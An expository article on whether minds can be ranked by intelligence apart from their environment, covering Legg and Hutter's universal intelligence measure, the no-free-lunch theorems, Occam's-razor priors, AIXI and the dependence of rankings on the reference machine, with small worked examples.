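# Can minds be ranked by intelligence independently of their environment?

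## What it means to rank minds independently of their environment

An environment-independent ordering of minds ranks them by intelligence without specifying where they are or what they are trying to do. People assume such an ordering in everyday speech. A teacher calls one pupil brighter than another, and a zoologist puts crows above pigeons, without adding "at arithmetic" or "in a forest". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) do the same with minds that do not yet exist. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mapped the space of possible minds and gave one region to things that might be "smarter than us, or much smarter than us", without naming an environment. Critics of this usage hold that "more intelligent than" is incomplete on its own, much as "to the left of" is incomplete without a viewpoint.

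Omitting the environment does little harm when comparing people. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) report wide agreement that standard intelligence tests, correctly applied, all measure approximately the same thing. But an IQ score only measures how a person performs relative to a larger group of people, and people have similar brains and senses. A person, a fly and a chess program have much less in common, so ranking all three requires a more abstract basis.

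### Agents, environments and performance

Most formal work on the question uses a model that Legg and Hutter took from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and "mind" will mean the same thing here. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. It sends the agent an observation o₁ and a reward r₁, a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action a₁, and the exchange continues, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… Formally, the agent is a function π that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment is a function μ that does the same for the next observation and reward. The model doesn't specify how either works inside, so π can represent a program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The agent's performance, written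 V(π, μ), is its expected total reward in environment μ.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" averages 50 cents a round and a player who always guesses "two" averages 25. If each coin is instead loaded to land heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. The ranking then reverses, because always guessing "two" earns an average of 81 cents a round and always guessing "one" earns 18. A third player, who counts the heads and changes the guess when the count looks lopsided, earns nearly as much as the better of the other two in both games, though this player needs some rounds to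 learn how the coins land. Legg and Hutter have this adaptability in mind when they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

The length of the game can also determine which agent scores higher. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. One standard remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence and saw that each discount rate would give a different one. They instead capped the total reward that any environment can pay out at 1, so that each environment's rewards determine how much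 early and late success count. Two games that differ only in length are then different environments.

No single environment is enough to rank agents by intelligence. Alexander (2019) proved this for deterministic agents in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. For any agent and any one environment, we can list the actions the agent takes there and build a second agent that performs them in order, whatever it observes. The second agent earns the same total reward without responding to its environment. Any sensible comparison of intelligence therefore has to cover many environments, and the first difficulties are choosing them and deciding how to combine the results.

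### What belongs to the environment

In this model the goal is part of the environment. Legg and Hutter wanted to test agents that cannot understand instructions, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do, and defined the goal as whatever earns reward. Specifying the environment therefore specifies the whole test, and a ranking that holds across environments must also hold across goals. This is a stronger requirement than the phrase "whatever environment they are in" suggests at first. As an example of how much the choice of goal matters, Legg and Hutter note that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

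Legg and Hutter's formal model also treats the agent's body as part of the environment. The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objected to their informal definition on the grounds that a gift of a billion dollars would help a person achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would call it a gift of intelligence. Physical strength and powerful friends raise the same problem. A commenter replied that the formal model already excludes all of these, because owning a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, and the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its way of turning histories into actions. One algorithm cannot be physically stronger than another, though it can be more charismatic if it has social skills built in or learns them easily, because that kind of charisma is a matter of choosing the right actions. The poster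 was not fully persuaded, since human strength, charisma and intelligence are all properties of the same physical body, and the commenter granted that the boundary is less clear for an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

Speed has almost no effect in the model. Because agent and environment take turns, a mind that needs a century for each move earns the same reward as one that needs a millisecond, provided they choose the same actions. Legg and Hutter did not regard turn-taking as a serious restriction. But making speed count requires building a clock into the environment, for example by letting the environment advance several steps while a slow agent is still computing, so fast and slow copies of the same mind then face different environments.

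Counting goals, bodies, wealth and clocks as part of the environment removes many everyday counterexamples. A shark catches more fish than a philosopher, but their bodies differ, so their minds were never in the same environment in the formal sense. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses. In the model, a rat's nose also belongs to the environment, since it determines which observations arrive. A strict comparison would give both minds the same senses and muscles, which is possible for software and close to impossible for animals. However, this broad definition makes a universal ranking harder to achieve, because environments vary far more than "surroundings" do in ordinary speech, and the ranking has to hold across all of that variation.

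### Four readings of "more intelligent than"

Someone who calls agent A more intelligent than agent B may mean any of four things:

- Dominance: A does at least as well as B in every environment of some class, and better in at least one.
- Majority: A does better than B in most environments of the class.
- Average: A has the higher average score, after each environment has received a weight.
- Best bet: in a real environment that nobody has examined yet, A is more likely than B to do better.

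These can differ even in a small invented example. Agent A explores and then plans, agent B memorises, and agent C takes any immediate reward. The scores run from 0 to 10. The weights favour simpler environments, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, which averages over all computable environments. The next column gives the share of real situations that resemble each environment.

| Environment | Weight in the average | Share of real situations | A | B | C |
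|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze that never changes | 40% | 10% | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Maze redrawn every day | 30% | 10% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Bargaining game | 20% | 20% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ten-move scramble for food | 10% | 60% | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Dominance doesn't rank any pair, because each agent beats each of the others somewhere. A comes first by majority, since it beats B in three of the four environments and C in three. B comes first by weighted average because it scores very high in the environment with the most weight. C is the best bet, since it beats both rivals in the food scramble and 60% of real situations resemble the scramble. The agents are the same under every method. If the weights matched the real shares, C would also have the highest weighted average, with 6.9 against 5.2 for A and 4.3 for B.

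In the two middle rows, by contrast, the agents have the same scores: A gets 6, B gets 5 and C gets 4 in both the redrawn maze and the bargaining game. If these were the only environments, all four readings would rank A above B and B above C. Environments are homogeneous if they share the features that decide which agent does better, even if they have little else in common, as with a maze and a bargaining game.

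### Total and partial orders

A total order ranks every pair of items, allowing ties, while a partial order may leave some pairs unranked. Both are transitive, so if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

Dominance yields a partial order. If A's score in the food scramble rose from 5 to 9, A would dominate C, but B would remain unranked against both. Across all possible environments, no deterministic agent dominates another that behaves differently, so dominance can rank minds only over a restricted class of environments. For any two deterministic agents that ever act differently, there is an earliest point at which some sequence of observations and rewards leads them to different actions. An environment can supply exactly that sequence, then give a reward of 1 for the first agent's action at that point, 0 for any other action, and nothing afterwards. The first agent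 outperforms the second there, and the second outperforms the first in an otherwise identical environment that rewards the second agent's action instead.

A weighted average yields a total order because it gives each agent a number, but someone has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter point out that with infinitely many environments, equal weights are mathematically impossible, so any average must favour some environments over others. The majority reading has the same problem, since "most" has no definite meaning in an infinite class until someone says how to measure shares of it. An agent that never falls behind another under any choice of weights must dominate it, because putting all the weight on a single environment makes the average equal to the score in that environment. The weights can also determine what kind of ability counts. Alexander and Hutter (2021) extended the model to include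 punishments and showed that, under certain symmetry conditions, every agent that ignores its rewards gets an intelligence score of exactly zero.

Majority may fail to yield an order of either kind. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in one environment, B, C, A in another, and C, A, B in a third. A beats B in two environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the ranking runs in a circle. If the three environments are equally common, the best-bet reading gives the same circle. This is the paradox of majority voting, and Alexander treats each environment as a voter on which of two agents is more intelligent. He then applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the theory of elections. It implies that with finitely many voters, only a dictatorship respects unanimous votes and also decides between any two candidates by the voters' preferences between those two alone. A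 dictatorship here would mean that a single environment decides every comparison, which the example of the reciting agent already rules out. Alexander notes a possible loophole, since the votes of environments are not free in the way the theorem assumes, but he conjectures that it would be hard to exploit. With infinitely many environments, a non-dictatorial rule does exist, and the comparison it gives is transitive. It relies on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical device that classifies every set of environments as a winning or losing bloc. Mathematicians can prove that such devices exist but cannot exhibit a concrete one. A consistent ranking of all deterministic agents is therefore possible in principle, but nobody could use this one to compare two actual agents, such as a crow and a pigeon.

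### The two arguments

The dispute is mostly about the best-bet reading. The case for an environment-independent ranking starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which are proofs that all search or learning methods perform equally on average over all possible problems of a given kind. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky connects these theorems with a universe in maximum disorder, which is not the universe anyone lives in. The argument measures agents by optimisation power. In Yudkowsky's description, which the post *mathematical measures of optimization power* quotes, this depends on how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one that came about. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

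1. The no-free-lunch theorems put all methods level only on average over all possible environments, and nearly all of those have no pattern that an agent could learn.
2. Real environments are orderly. The same physical laws hold in all of them, and the near future mostly resembles the recent past.
3. Compared with all possible environments, real ones are therefore homogeneous.
4. Homogeneous environments seldom reverse the ranking of two agents by optimisation power.
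5. So if A has shown more optimisation power than B in the real environments where people have observed both, A will probably show more in the next one.
6. When nothing particular is known about an environment, it is reasonable to presume the probable result.
7. Conclusion: "A is more intelligent than B" can stand as a default, without naming an environment.

The counterargument accepts the theorems and the orderliness of the world, and parts company over what follows from them:

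1. Real environments differ in how much time they allow, what thinking costs in them, how well past experience carries over, and what the other agents in them do.
2. These features often decide which of two agents does better.
3. So real environments are not homogeneous in the sense the ranking requires, however much physics they share.
4. Many of them reverse the ranking of two agents, and these include common situations as well as contrived ones.
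5. Any overall ranking also depends on which environments someone counts and how heavily, and different reasonable choices put different agents first.
6. A presumption that often fails, or that holds only for one way of counting, is a poor guide to an unexamined environment.
7. Conclusion: "A is more intelligent than B" is incomplete until someone names the environments.

Both sides accept that real environments resemble one another far more than randomly chosen ones would. They disagree about whether this homogeneity extends to the features that decide who wins, which is largely a question of fact.

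### Why one counterexample is not enough

Yudkowsky writes that, among all the minds a trillion bits can specify, a claim about every mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind of some kind exists has as many chances to be true. The same reasoning applies to environments, which are at least as numerous. The claim that mind A does at least as well as mind B in every environment is almost certainly false, because some environment almost certainly reverses the ranking. Knowing this doesn't help much in deciding which mind to bet on.

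A single environment that reverses the ranking refutes dominance over any class that contains it. It doesn't refute the best-bet reading, because a best bet is a default that people hold when they know nothing specific about a case and give up when they learn more. "Birds fly" is a sound default about an unseen bird, even though penguins don't fly. In the table, C remains the best bet for an unexamined situation although it loses to both rivals in 40% of cases. If the situation turns out to be a maze that never changes, a sensible person switches to B, but the earlier bet on C was still right given the information available.

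To overturn the default, a critic has to show that reversals are frequent among the environments that agents actually meet, or that the answer depends on an arbitrary way of counting them. A defender has to show that reversals are rare. Proving that some agent wins on average over all computable environments would not be enough, just as the weighted average in the table did not identify the best bet. It is also unclear how often anyone needs the default, since people choosing between two agents usually know something about the job, and the more they know, the less a general ranking helps them.

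## 1997 to 2011: the no-free-lunch theorems and their limits

The best known of the no-free-lunch theorems concerns optimisation, which means finding the point where some quantity is lowest or highest. By the 1990s researchers had several general-purpose methods for this, such as evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that no such method is better than another on average if every possible problem counts equally.

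### What the theorem assumes

In this setting, a problem is a function f that gives each point of a search space X a value from a set Y. Both sets are finite, as they always are on a digital computer, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| is the number of points and |Y| is the number of values. A search method evaluates one point, uses the result to choose another point it has not yet tried, and so on. The method is an agent, each choice of a point is an action, and the function and the scoring rule together are the environment.

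After m evaluations the method has read a sequence of m values. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods a and b, and any such sequence d:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a reads the sequence d in m evaluations of f, and the sum runs over every possible function. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) puts this in terms of probability. If all functions are equally likely, the values read have the same probability distribution for every method, so any score that depends only on those values has the same average for every method. The score could be the best value so far or, as in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026), the number of evaluations needed to first reach the lowest value. It can't include computing time. Averaged over all functions, a method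 that climbs uphill is therefore no better at finding a maximum than one that walks downhill or picks points at random.

The no-free-lunch theorem depends on a rule against trying a point twice. Many practical methods do return to old points, and Wolpert and Macready handled them by counting only evaluations of new ones. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) examines methods that revisit points and reports that they break the theorem's conditions.

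In the original theorem, the function also stays fixed during the search. Wolpert and Macready extended the result to functions that change between evaluations by averaging over all the one-to-one ways they could change and leaving out the first evaluation. But methods can differ when the kind of change is fixed in advance. For example, if every value shifts one position at each step, a method that shifts with them reads the same value every time, while other methods need not. Neither version of the theorem covers agents that can alter the environment by acting on it, as those in the previous section can. Hibbard later proved a version for agents in finite-state environments.

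### Eight functions

The smallest useful case has three points, each with the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. The goal is to find a 1 within two evaluations. One method, Left, evaluates points 1 and 2, and another, Right, evaluates points 2 and 3.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Left finds a 1 | Right finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no |
| 001 | no | yes |
| 010 | yes | yes |
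| 011 | yes | yes |
| 100 | yes | no |
| 101 | yes | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes |

Each method finds a 1 in six of the eight functions. Only Left finds one in 100, only Right finds one in 001, and they tie on the rest.

Left and Right also match in how often they read each sequence of results. Each reads two 0s on exactly two functions, Left on 000 and 001 and Right on 000 and 100. Each also reads 01, 10 and 11 on two functions apiece. Choosing the second point based on the first result doesn't help. A method that starts at point 2, then goes to point 1 if it reads a 1 and to point 3 if it reads a 0, still reads each of the four sequences on exactly two functions. But a method that tries point 1 twice finds a 1 in only four functions. Left finds a 1 in those four and in 010 and 011, so it dominates the repeating method over all eight functions.

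The general proof proceeds one evaluation at a time. Whichever point the method tries first, each possible value occurs there in 1/|Y| of the functions. Among the functions that match the values seen so far, every value is still equally common at each untried point, because the full set of functions contains every combination of values. The next evaluation therefore divides these functions into |Y| groups of equal size, whichever untried point the method chooses. After m evaluations, each possible sequence of values has occurred on exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions. For Left and Right that is 2^(3−2), or two. The result also holds for methods that choose their points at random.

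### What equal averages leave open

Two methods can have equal average performance without winning on equally many functions, because a few large wins can offset many small ones. In the abstract of an early report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready (1995) wrote that if one method beats another on some functions, then "loosely speaking" there must be exactly as many functions where the reverse is true. In their 1997 abstract, they dropped the claim about numbers and wrote only that better performance on one class of problems is offset on another.

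The theorems also don't require many reversals. If someone ranks Left above Right, only one of the eight functions reverses the ranking, and six produce ties. The number of ties depends on the methods and the score. If each method gets one evaluation, a method that tries point 1 and a method that tries point 3 each win on two functions and tie on the other four. Wolpert and Macready showed that wins always balance in this way when the two methods never evaluate the same point, as with two hill climbers that start far apart.

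When the searches overlap, the wins may be lopsided. Wolpert and Macready constructed an example with three points, three possible values and two evaluations:

- Method A starts at point 1. It goes to point 2 if it reads a 1 or a 2, and to point 3 if it reads a 3.
- Method B starts at point 2. It goes to point 1 if it reads a 1, and to point 3 if it reads a 2.
- Reading a 2 and a 3, in either order, scores two points. Reading a 1 and a 2 scores nothing, and any other pair scores one point.

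On the function 123, method A reads 1 and 2 and scores 0, while method B reads 2 and 3 and scores 2. No function gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction, meaning that B sometimes beats A by more than A ever beats B.

Wolpert and Macready don't specify where B goes after reading a 3. If it goes to point 1, A wins on five of the 27 functions, each by one point. B wins on four, three by one point and one by two, and the methods tie on the other 18. Both average exactly one point, as the theorem requires, but A wins more often and B has the largest win. Wolpert and Macready did not know how common such asymmetries are, and they considered the question difficult.

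A critic of environment-independent rankings therefore can't use the theorem to work out how often reversals happen, even over all possible functions. The theorem does rule out one way to defend such rankings. When every function counts equally, all methods that never test the same point twice have the same average score, so a defender can't rank them by that average.

### Sets that are closed under permutation

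Nobody has to search every possible function, so it matters which smaller sets the result holds for. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001. Igel and Toussaint restate it in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (2003): all methods perform equally over a set of functions, on every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging the values of any function in the set among the points always gives another function in the set.

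The set {100, 010, 001} is closed because it contains every function with a single 1. Any method that evaluates two different points, including Left and Right, finds the 1 in two of the three functions. The set {100, 010} is not closed, because moving the 1 to point 3 gives a function outside it. On this set, Left finds the 1 in both functions and Right finds it in only one, so Left dominates Right.

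Closed sets are rare. A closed set that contains one function must contain all functions with the same mix of values. The eight functions fall into four such groups, according to whether they have zero, one, two or three 1s. Any combination of whole groups is closed, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets out of 255. Igel and Toussaint proved that the general number is 2^C − 1, where C is the number of ways to choose |X| items from |X| + |Y| − 1. With eight points instead of three, and still two values, 511 sets out of about 10⁷⁷ are closed.

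That count alone is weak evidence about the sets people care about, since real problems are not random selections from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint raised this objection themselves and replied that most real search spaces have neighbouring points, between which values usually don't jump from one extreme to the other. For example, the hottest and coldest places on a continent are rarely next to each other. A rearrangement could put them side by side, so a set of functions that excludes such jumps is not closed. A set that limits the number of local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours, is also not closed if some rearrangement would exceed the limit.

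In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint make explicit that the condition also includes equal weights. However, some weightings that are very far from uniform still give no reason to prefer one method to another. Suppose each of the three points independently has a 90% chance of holding a 1. The function 111 is then far more likely than 000, but Left and Right both find a 1 in 99% of cases. They remain equal because all rearrangements of a function are still equally likely.

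Showing that a set is not closed is also only a small step towards a ranking. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) considers functions built by adding terms with two variables each, and the set of these functions is not closed. The paper calls the consequence "rather weak": at least two methods get different results on at least one measure of performance. The lack of closure doesn't show which method is better or by how much.

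### Why the structure has to suit the method

Wolpert and Macready never suggested that people face all functions equally often. They wrote that the problems in front of a practitioner certainly don't have a flat distribution. If P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand, a method's chance of reading the sequence d is

P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f)

so a method does well when the functions it handles well are the likely ones. Wolpert and Macready call such a method "aligned" with its problems. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, where years of research have produced methods aligned with the cases that interest researchers.

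However, they denied that the mere presence of structure is enough to favour a particular method. Two sets taken from the eight functions show why. If the values never rise from point 1 to point 3, the possible functions are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Left finds a 1 in three of these and Right in two, and Left dominates. If the values never fall, the possible functions are 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set is just as orderly, but Right dominates.

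Now suppose someone knows that the values either never fall or never rise from left to right, but not which. Six functions remain, since only 010 and 101 are impossible. Left and Right each find a 1 in four of them. A method that evaluates the two end points finds a 1 in five of them, and it does at least as well as Left and Right on all six. This vague knowledge is enough to rank one method first, although the three methods are equal over all eight functions.

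The reply that our universe is orderly therefore doesn't settle whether real environments are homogeneous in the way a default ranking requires. Order can favour one method throughout, as in the six functions, but it doesn't always, as the two opposed sets show.

Later writers have disagreed about whether equal weighting deserves special status. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Wolpert had argued that it does, at least for learning problems, and that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. The philosopher Schurz replied that equal weighting is a strong bias, because it amounts to being certain that the world has no regularities to learn from. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes equal weighting as a tool for proving results about other distributions and for comparing methods, and does not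 assume that real problems follow it. On that view, the theorem is compatible with large and lasting differences between agents in the real world, but it does not help identify them.

### Past success as a guide

The argument for a default ranking also infers future success from past success, and another of Wolpert and Macready's theorems bears on that inference. It applies when two methods have each searched part of the same function and one must be chosen for the rest of the search. Choosing the method that has found the better value works exactly as well as choosing the one that has found the worse value, on average over all pairs of methods that could have made those two partial searches. This is true of any function, however orderly.

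This is because a method, in this theory, is a complete list of instructions for every possible history, and the instructions it has already followed don't restrict the later ones. For each method that has searched well and will continue to, the average includes many others that made the same choices so far but will make arbitrary ones from now on.

Giving equal weight to all possible methods is no more realistic than giving equal weight to all possible functions. A crow that has opened five puzzle boxes is not using a method drawn at random from all those that would have opened them. Still, the theorem shows that a defender of the default must assume both that environments resemble one another and that the agent's past success came from something that will continue to work. Wolpert makes a similar point about cross-validation, the common practice of choosing a learning method by testing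 it on data held back from training. He writes that this practice has no justification without some assumption about how the candidate methods relate to the problems they will face.

### A free lunch for simple problems

Even if a method has to suit the structure of its problems, one kind of structure might be general enough to assume everywhere. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proposed simplicity. They studied classification rather than optimisation. They considered optimisation more complex because the searcher's actions affect what it observes later. In classification, each item has a correct label. A learner receives the labels of some items and guesses the rest, and its loss is the share of its guesses that are wrong.

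If there are two labels and every possible labelling has equal weight, every learner has an expected loss of exactly 1/2, because the known labels contain no information about the unknown ones. Lattimore and Hutter reject equal weighting for this reason, since it would imply that after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one.

Their alternative gives more weight to labellings that a short computer program can produce. A string of a million 1s has a very short description, while the results of a million coin tosses usually need a description of about a million bits. The Solomonoff prior turns this into a weighting:

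M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers all programs p that make a chosen universal computer, the reference machine, print output beginning with the string x. Each additional bit in a program halves its contribution, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. Lattimore and Hutter rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

They then proved that some learner has an expected loss below 1/2. The proof assumes two labels and a set of 2ⁿ items, of which the learner has seen all but a fixed number k, with n sufficiently large. It uses a simple learner:

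1. If every label so far is 1, the learner guesses 1 for the remaining items. The labelling in which every item has the label 1 is so simple that its weight stays above some positive number δ however many items there are. The learner makes no mistakes on it.
2. Some other labellings also start with nothing but 1s and differ only among the k unseen items. As n grows, specifying where the exceptions are takes more and more information, and the combined weight of these labellings shrinks towards zero.
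3. In all other cases the learner always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, whichever has the lower expected loss. One of these must have a loss of 1/2 or less, because each is wrong exactly where the other is right.

The total loss is therefore less than (1 − δ)/2 plus a quantity that vanishes as n grows. If δ were 2%, the guarantee would be a loss of about 49% instead of 50%. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". It shows that learners are no longer all equal, since one that always made the opposite guesses would have a loss above 1/2, but it doesn't show which of two given learners is better or that the difference is large enough to notice.

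A second, stronger result concerns a learner that finds the simplest labelling consistent with the known labels and uses it for the rest. When the labelled share θ of the n items is small, n is large and the items are simple to describe, the loss is below roughly 2K/(nθ), where K is the complexity of the true labelling in bits. With a million items, a tenth of them labelled, and a true labelling that takes 500 bits to describe, the bound is about 1%, before additive constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 each. The bound holds for every sufficiently simple labelling, whatever its pattern, so the result comes closer to describing a learner that is good in general. But no program can carry out the procedure exactly, because the complexity of a string is not computable. Practical versions have to approximate the complexity with compression software.

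Both results depend on assumptions about the world that can't be checked mathematically. The Solomonoff prior assumes, in the spirit of Occam's razor, that simple problems are more likely. The second result needs no such prior, but its bound is useful only if the problem is simple, and it requires a broad selection of labelled items, such as a random one. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, in which the correct label is the first digit. The first eight strings are all labelled 0. If the learner sees only those labels, the simplest rule that fits them is probably that every label is 0, and the learner gets the other eight strings wrong. A crude learner that always guesses 1 would get them all right. If the labelled strings were chosen at random instead, the learner that looks for the simplest rule would probably make no mistakes,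 and the crude one would be wrong about half the time.

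## 2005 to 2025: ranking agents over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter had used the same preference for simplicity to score agents several years before Lattimore and Hutter applied it to classification. Legg and Hutter's proposed score, universal intelligence, averages an agent's reward over every environment a computer can simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. It grew out of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described at length in a 2005 book. The score gives each agent a single number, which puts a person, a fly and a chess program on one scale without anyone having to choose a particular environment. Someone still has to choose the weights, though, and most of the later work is about where they come from.

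### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward, as before. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on the reference machine. As in the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights sum to at most 1 because no program for the reference machine is the beginning of another. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

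An environment can involve chance and still be computable, because a program describing it only has to calculate probabilities. Legg and Hutter left out environments that no program can describe, since nobody could test an agent in them on a computer. They thought this excluded little of importance, because every law of standard physics is computable in this sense.

The weights are based on Occam's razor. An agent that has seen part of an environment can usually find many explanations that fit, and Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest. For example, the rule 2k fits the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 10 next. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits but gives 58. On intelligence tests, the correct answer is 10. Giving simple environments more weight raises the average reward of agents that use the razor.

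Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a less intelligent agent will sometimes do better than a more intelligent one. They describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?", and the player keeps each note by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to answer "Yes" every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

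*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Hibbard (2008) objected in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that shorter programs make better explanations, but the programs in Υ serve as test questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard conceded that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

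### The order among simple agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later worked on an approximation for practical tests. In the original paper, Legg and Hutter instead reasoned about which of several simple agents would score higher:

- The random agent picks every action with equal probability, so it misses even the simplest patterns.
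- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well and can do nothing else.
- The one-step agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the best action in the table 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.
- The two-step agent does the same, but its table takes account of the last two actions, rewards and observations.
- The planner uses the two-step table to maximise the sum of the next two rewards, instead of the next one alone.

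Legg and Hutter rank the random agent, the one-step agent, the two-step agent and the planner in that order, from lowest to highest. They put Deep Blue below the one-step agent because chess is complex and therefore has very little weight in the score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, a perfect record at chess would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to the score.

Two small environments illustrate the upper part of the order. In one, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous action. The one-step agent can't learn this, because its table doesn't record its last action, but the two-step agent can. The other environment is a playground slide. In cycle k, the reward is 2^(−k−4) for resting at the bottom, zero for climbing, and 2^(−k) for sliding down in the cycle after a climb. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding gets more than five times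 as much reward as one that always rests. The two-step agent mostly rests, because resting has the higher immediate reward, while the planner learns to climb.

These examples make the order plausible but don't prove it. Legg and Hutter say only that the more flexible agent does better "in general", and it is easy to find environments where it does worse. Suppose one of two buttons always gives a reward, and most of the reward comes early. The one-step agent will usually get more reward because it has to learn only two averages, while the two-step agent has to learn separate averages for each recent history. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They were unsure even where to place humans, whose brains are so specialised for human senses that some learning algorithms might outscore them.

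### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest Υ. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities, considers all possible continuations, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. This maximises Υ almost by definition, since Υ is the expected reward under the same starting weights. No computer can run AIXI, because K is uncomputable, but an ordinary program can get arbitrarily close to its score by storing AIXI's first moves in a very large table.

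AIXI's first place depends on the choice of reference machine, as an invented case with only two environments, each lasting a single action, shows. In the first environment, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. If their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. AIXI goes left and scores 1/8, and an agent that goes right scores 1/32. On a reference machine with the program lengths swapped, the agent that goes right would score 1/8, and the AIXI defined on the original machine would score only 1/32.

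Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could matter. A universal machine can run another's programs if it is first given a translation program. If the translations in both directions take at most c bits, K changes by at most c bits, and each environment's weight changes by a factor of at most 2^c. Two agents are therefore guaranteed to keep their order only when one scores more than 4^c times as high as the other, because changing machines could shrink the higher score and raise the lower one. With ten-bit translations, the lead would have to be more than a million to one. Such a lead would be impossible if a 10-bit program described an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1, because every agent would then score at least 1/1,024, and no agent can score more than 1.

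Legg and Hutter wrote that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. They also reported that the order of their simple agents changed little across natural choices of reference machine.

### A machine built to favour one environment

Hibbard proved that, without a restriction on the reference machine, one environment can determine almost the entire score. His construction starts with an ordinary reference machine and any chosen environment, such as chess, and builds a new machine as follows:

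1. The one-bit program "1" simulates the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2.
2. Programs that start with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never produce anything.
3. Programs that start with eleven 0s run on the ordinary machine, which reads whatever comes after the 0s.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run every ordinary program with eleven extra bits added. But all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048, so an agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus at most 0.0005. Any two agents whose rewards at chess differ by more than 0.001 therefore rank in the order of their chess results. On this machine Deep Blue would score far above the one-step agent, which reverses Legg and Hutter's order. Adding more 0s would make the influence of the other environments arbitrarily small.

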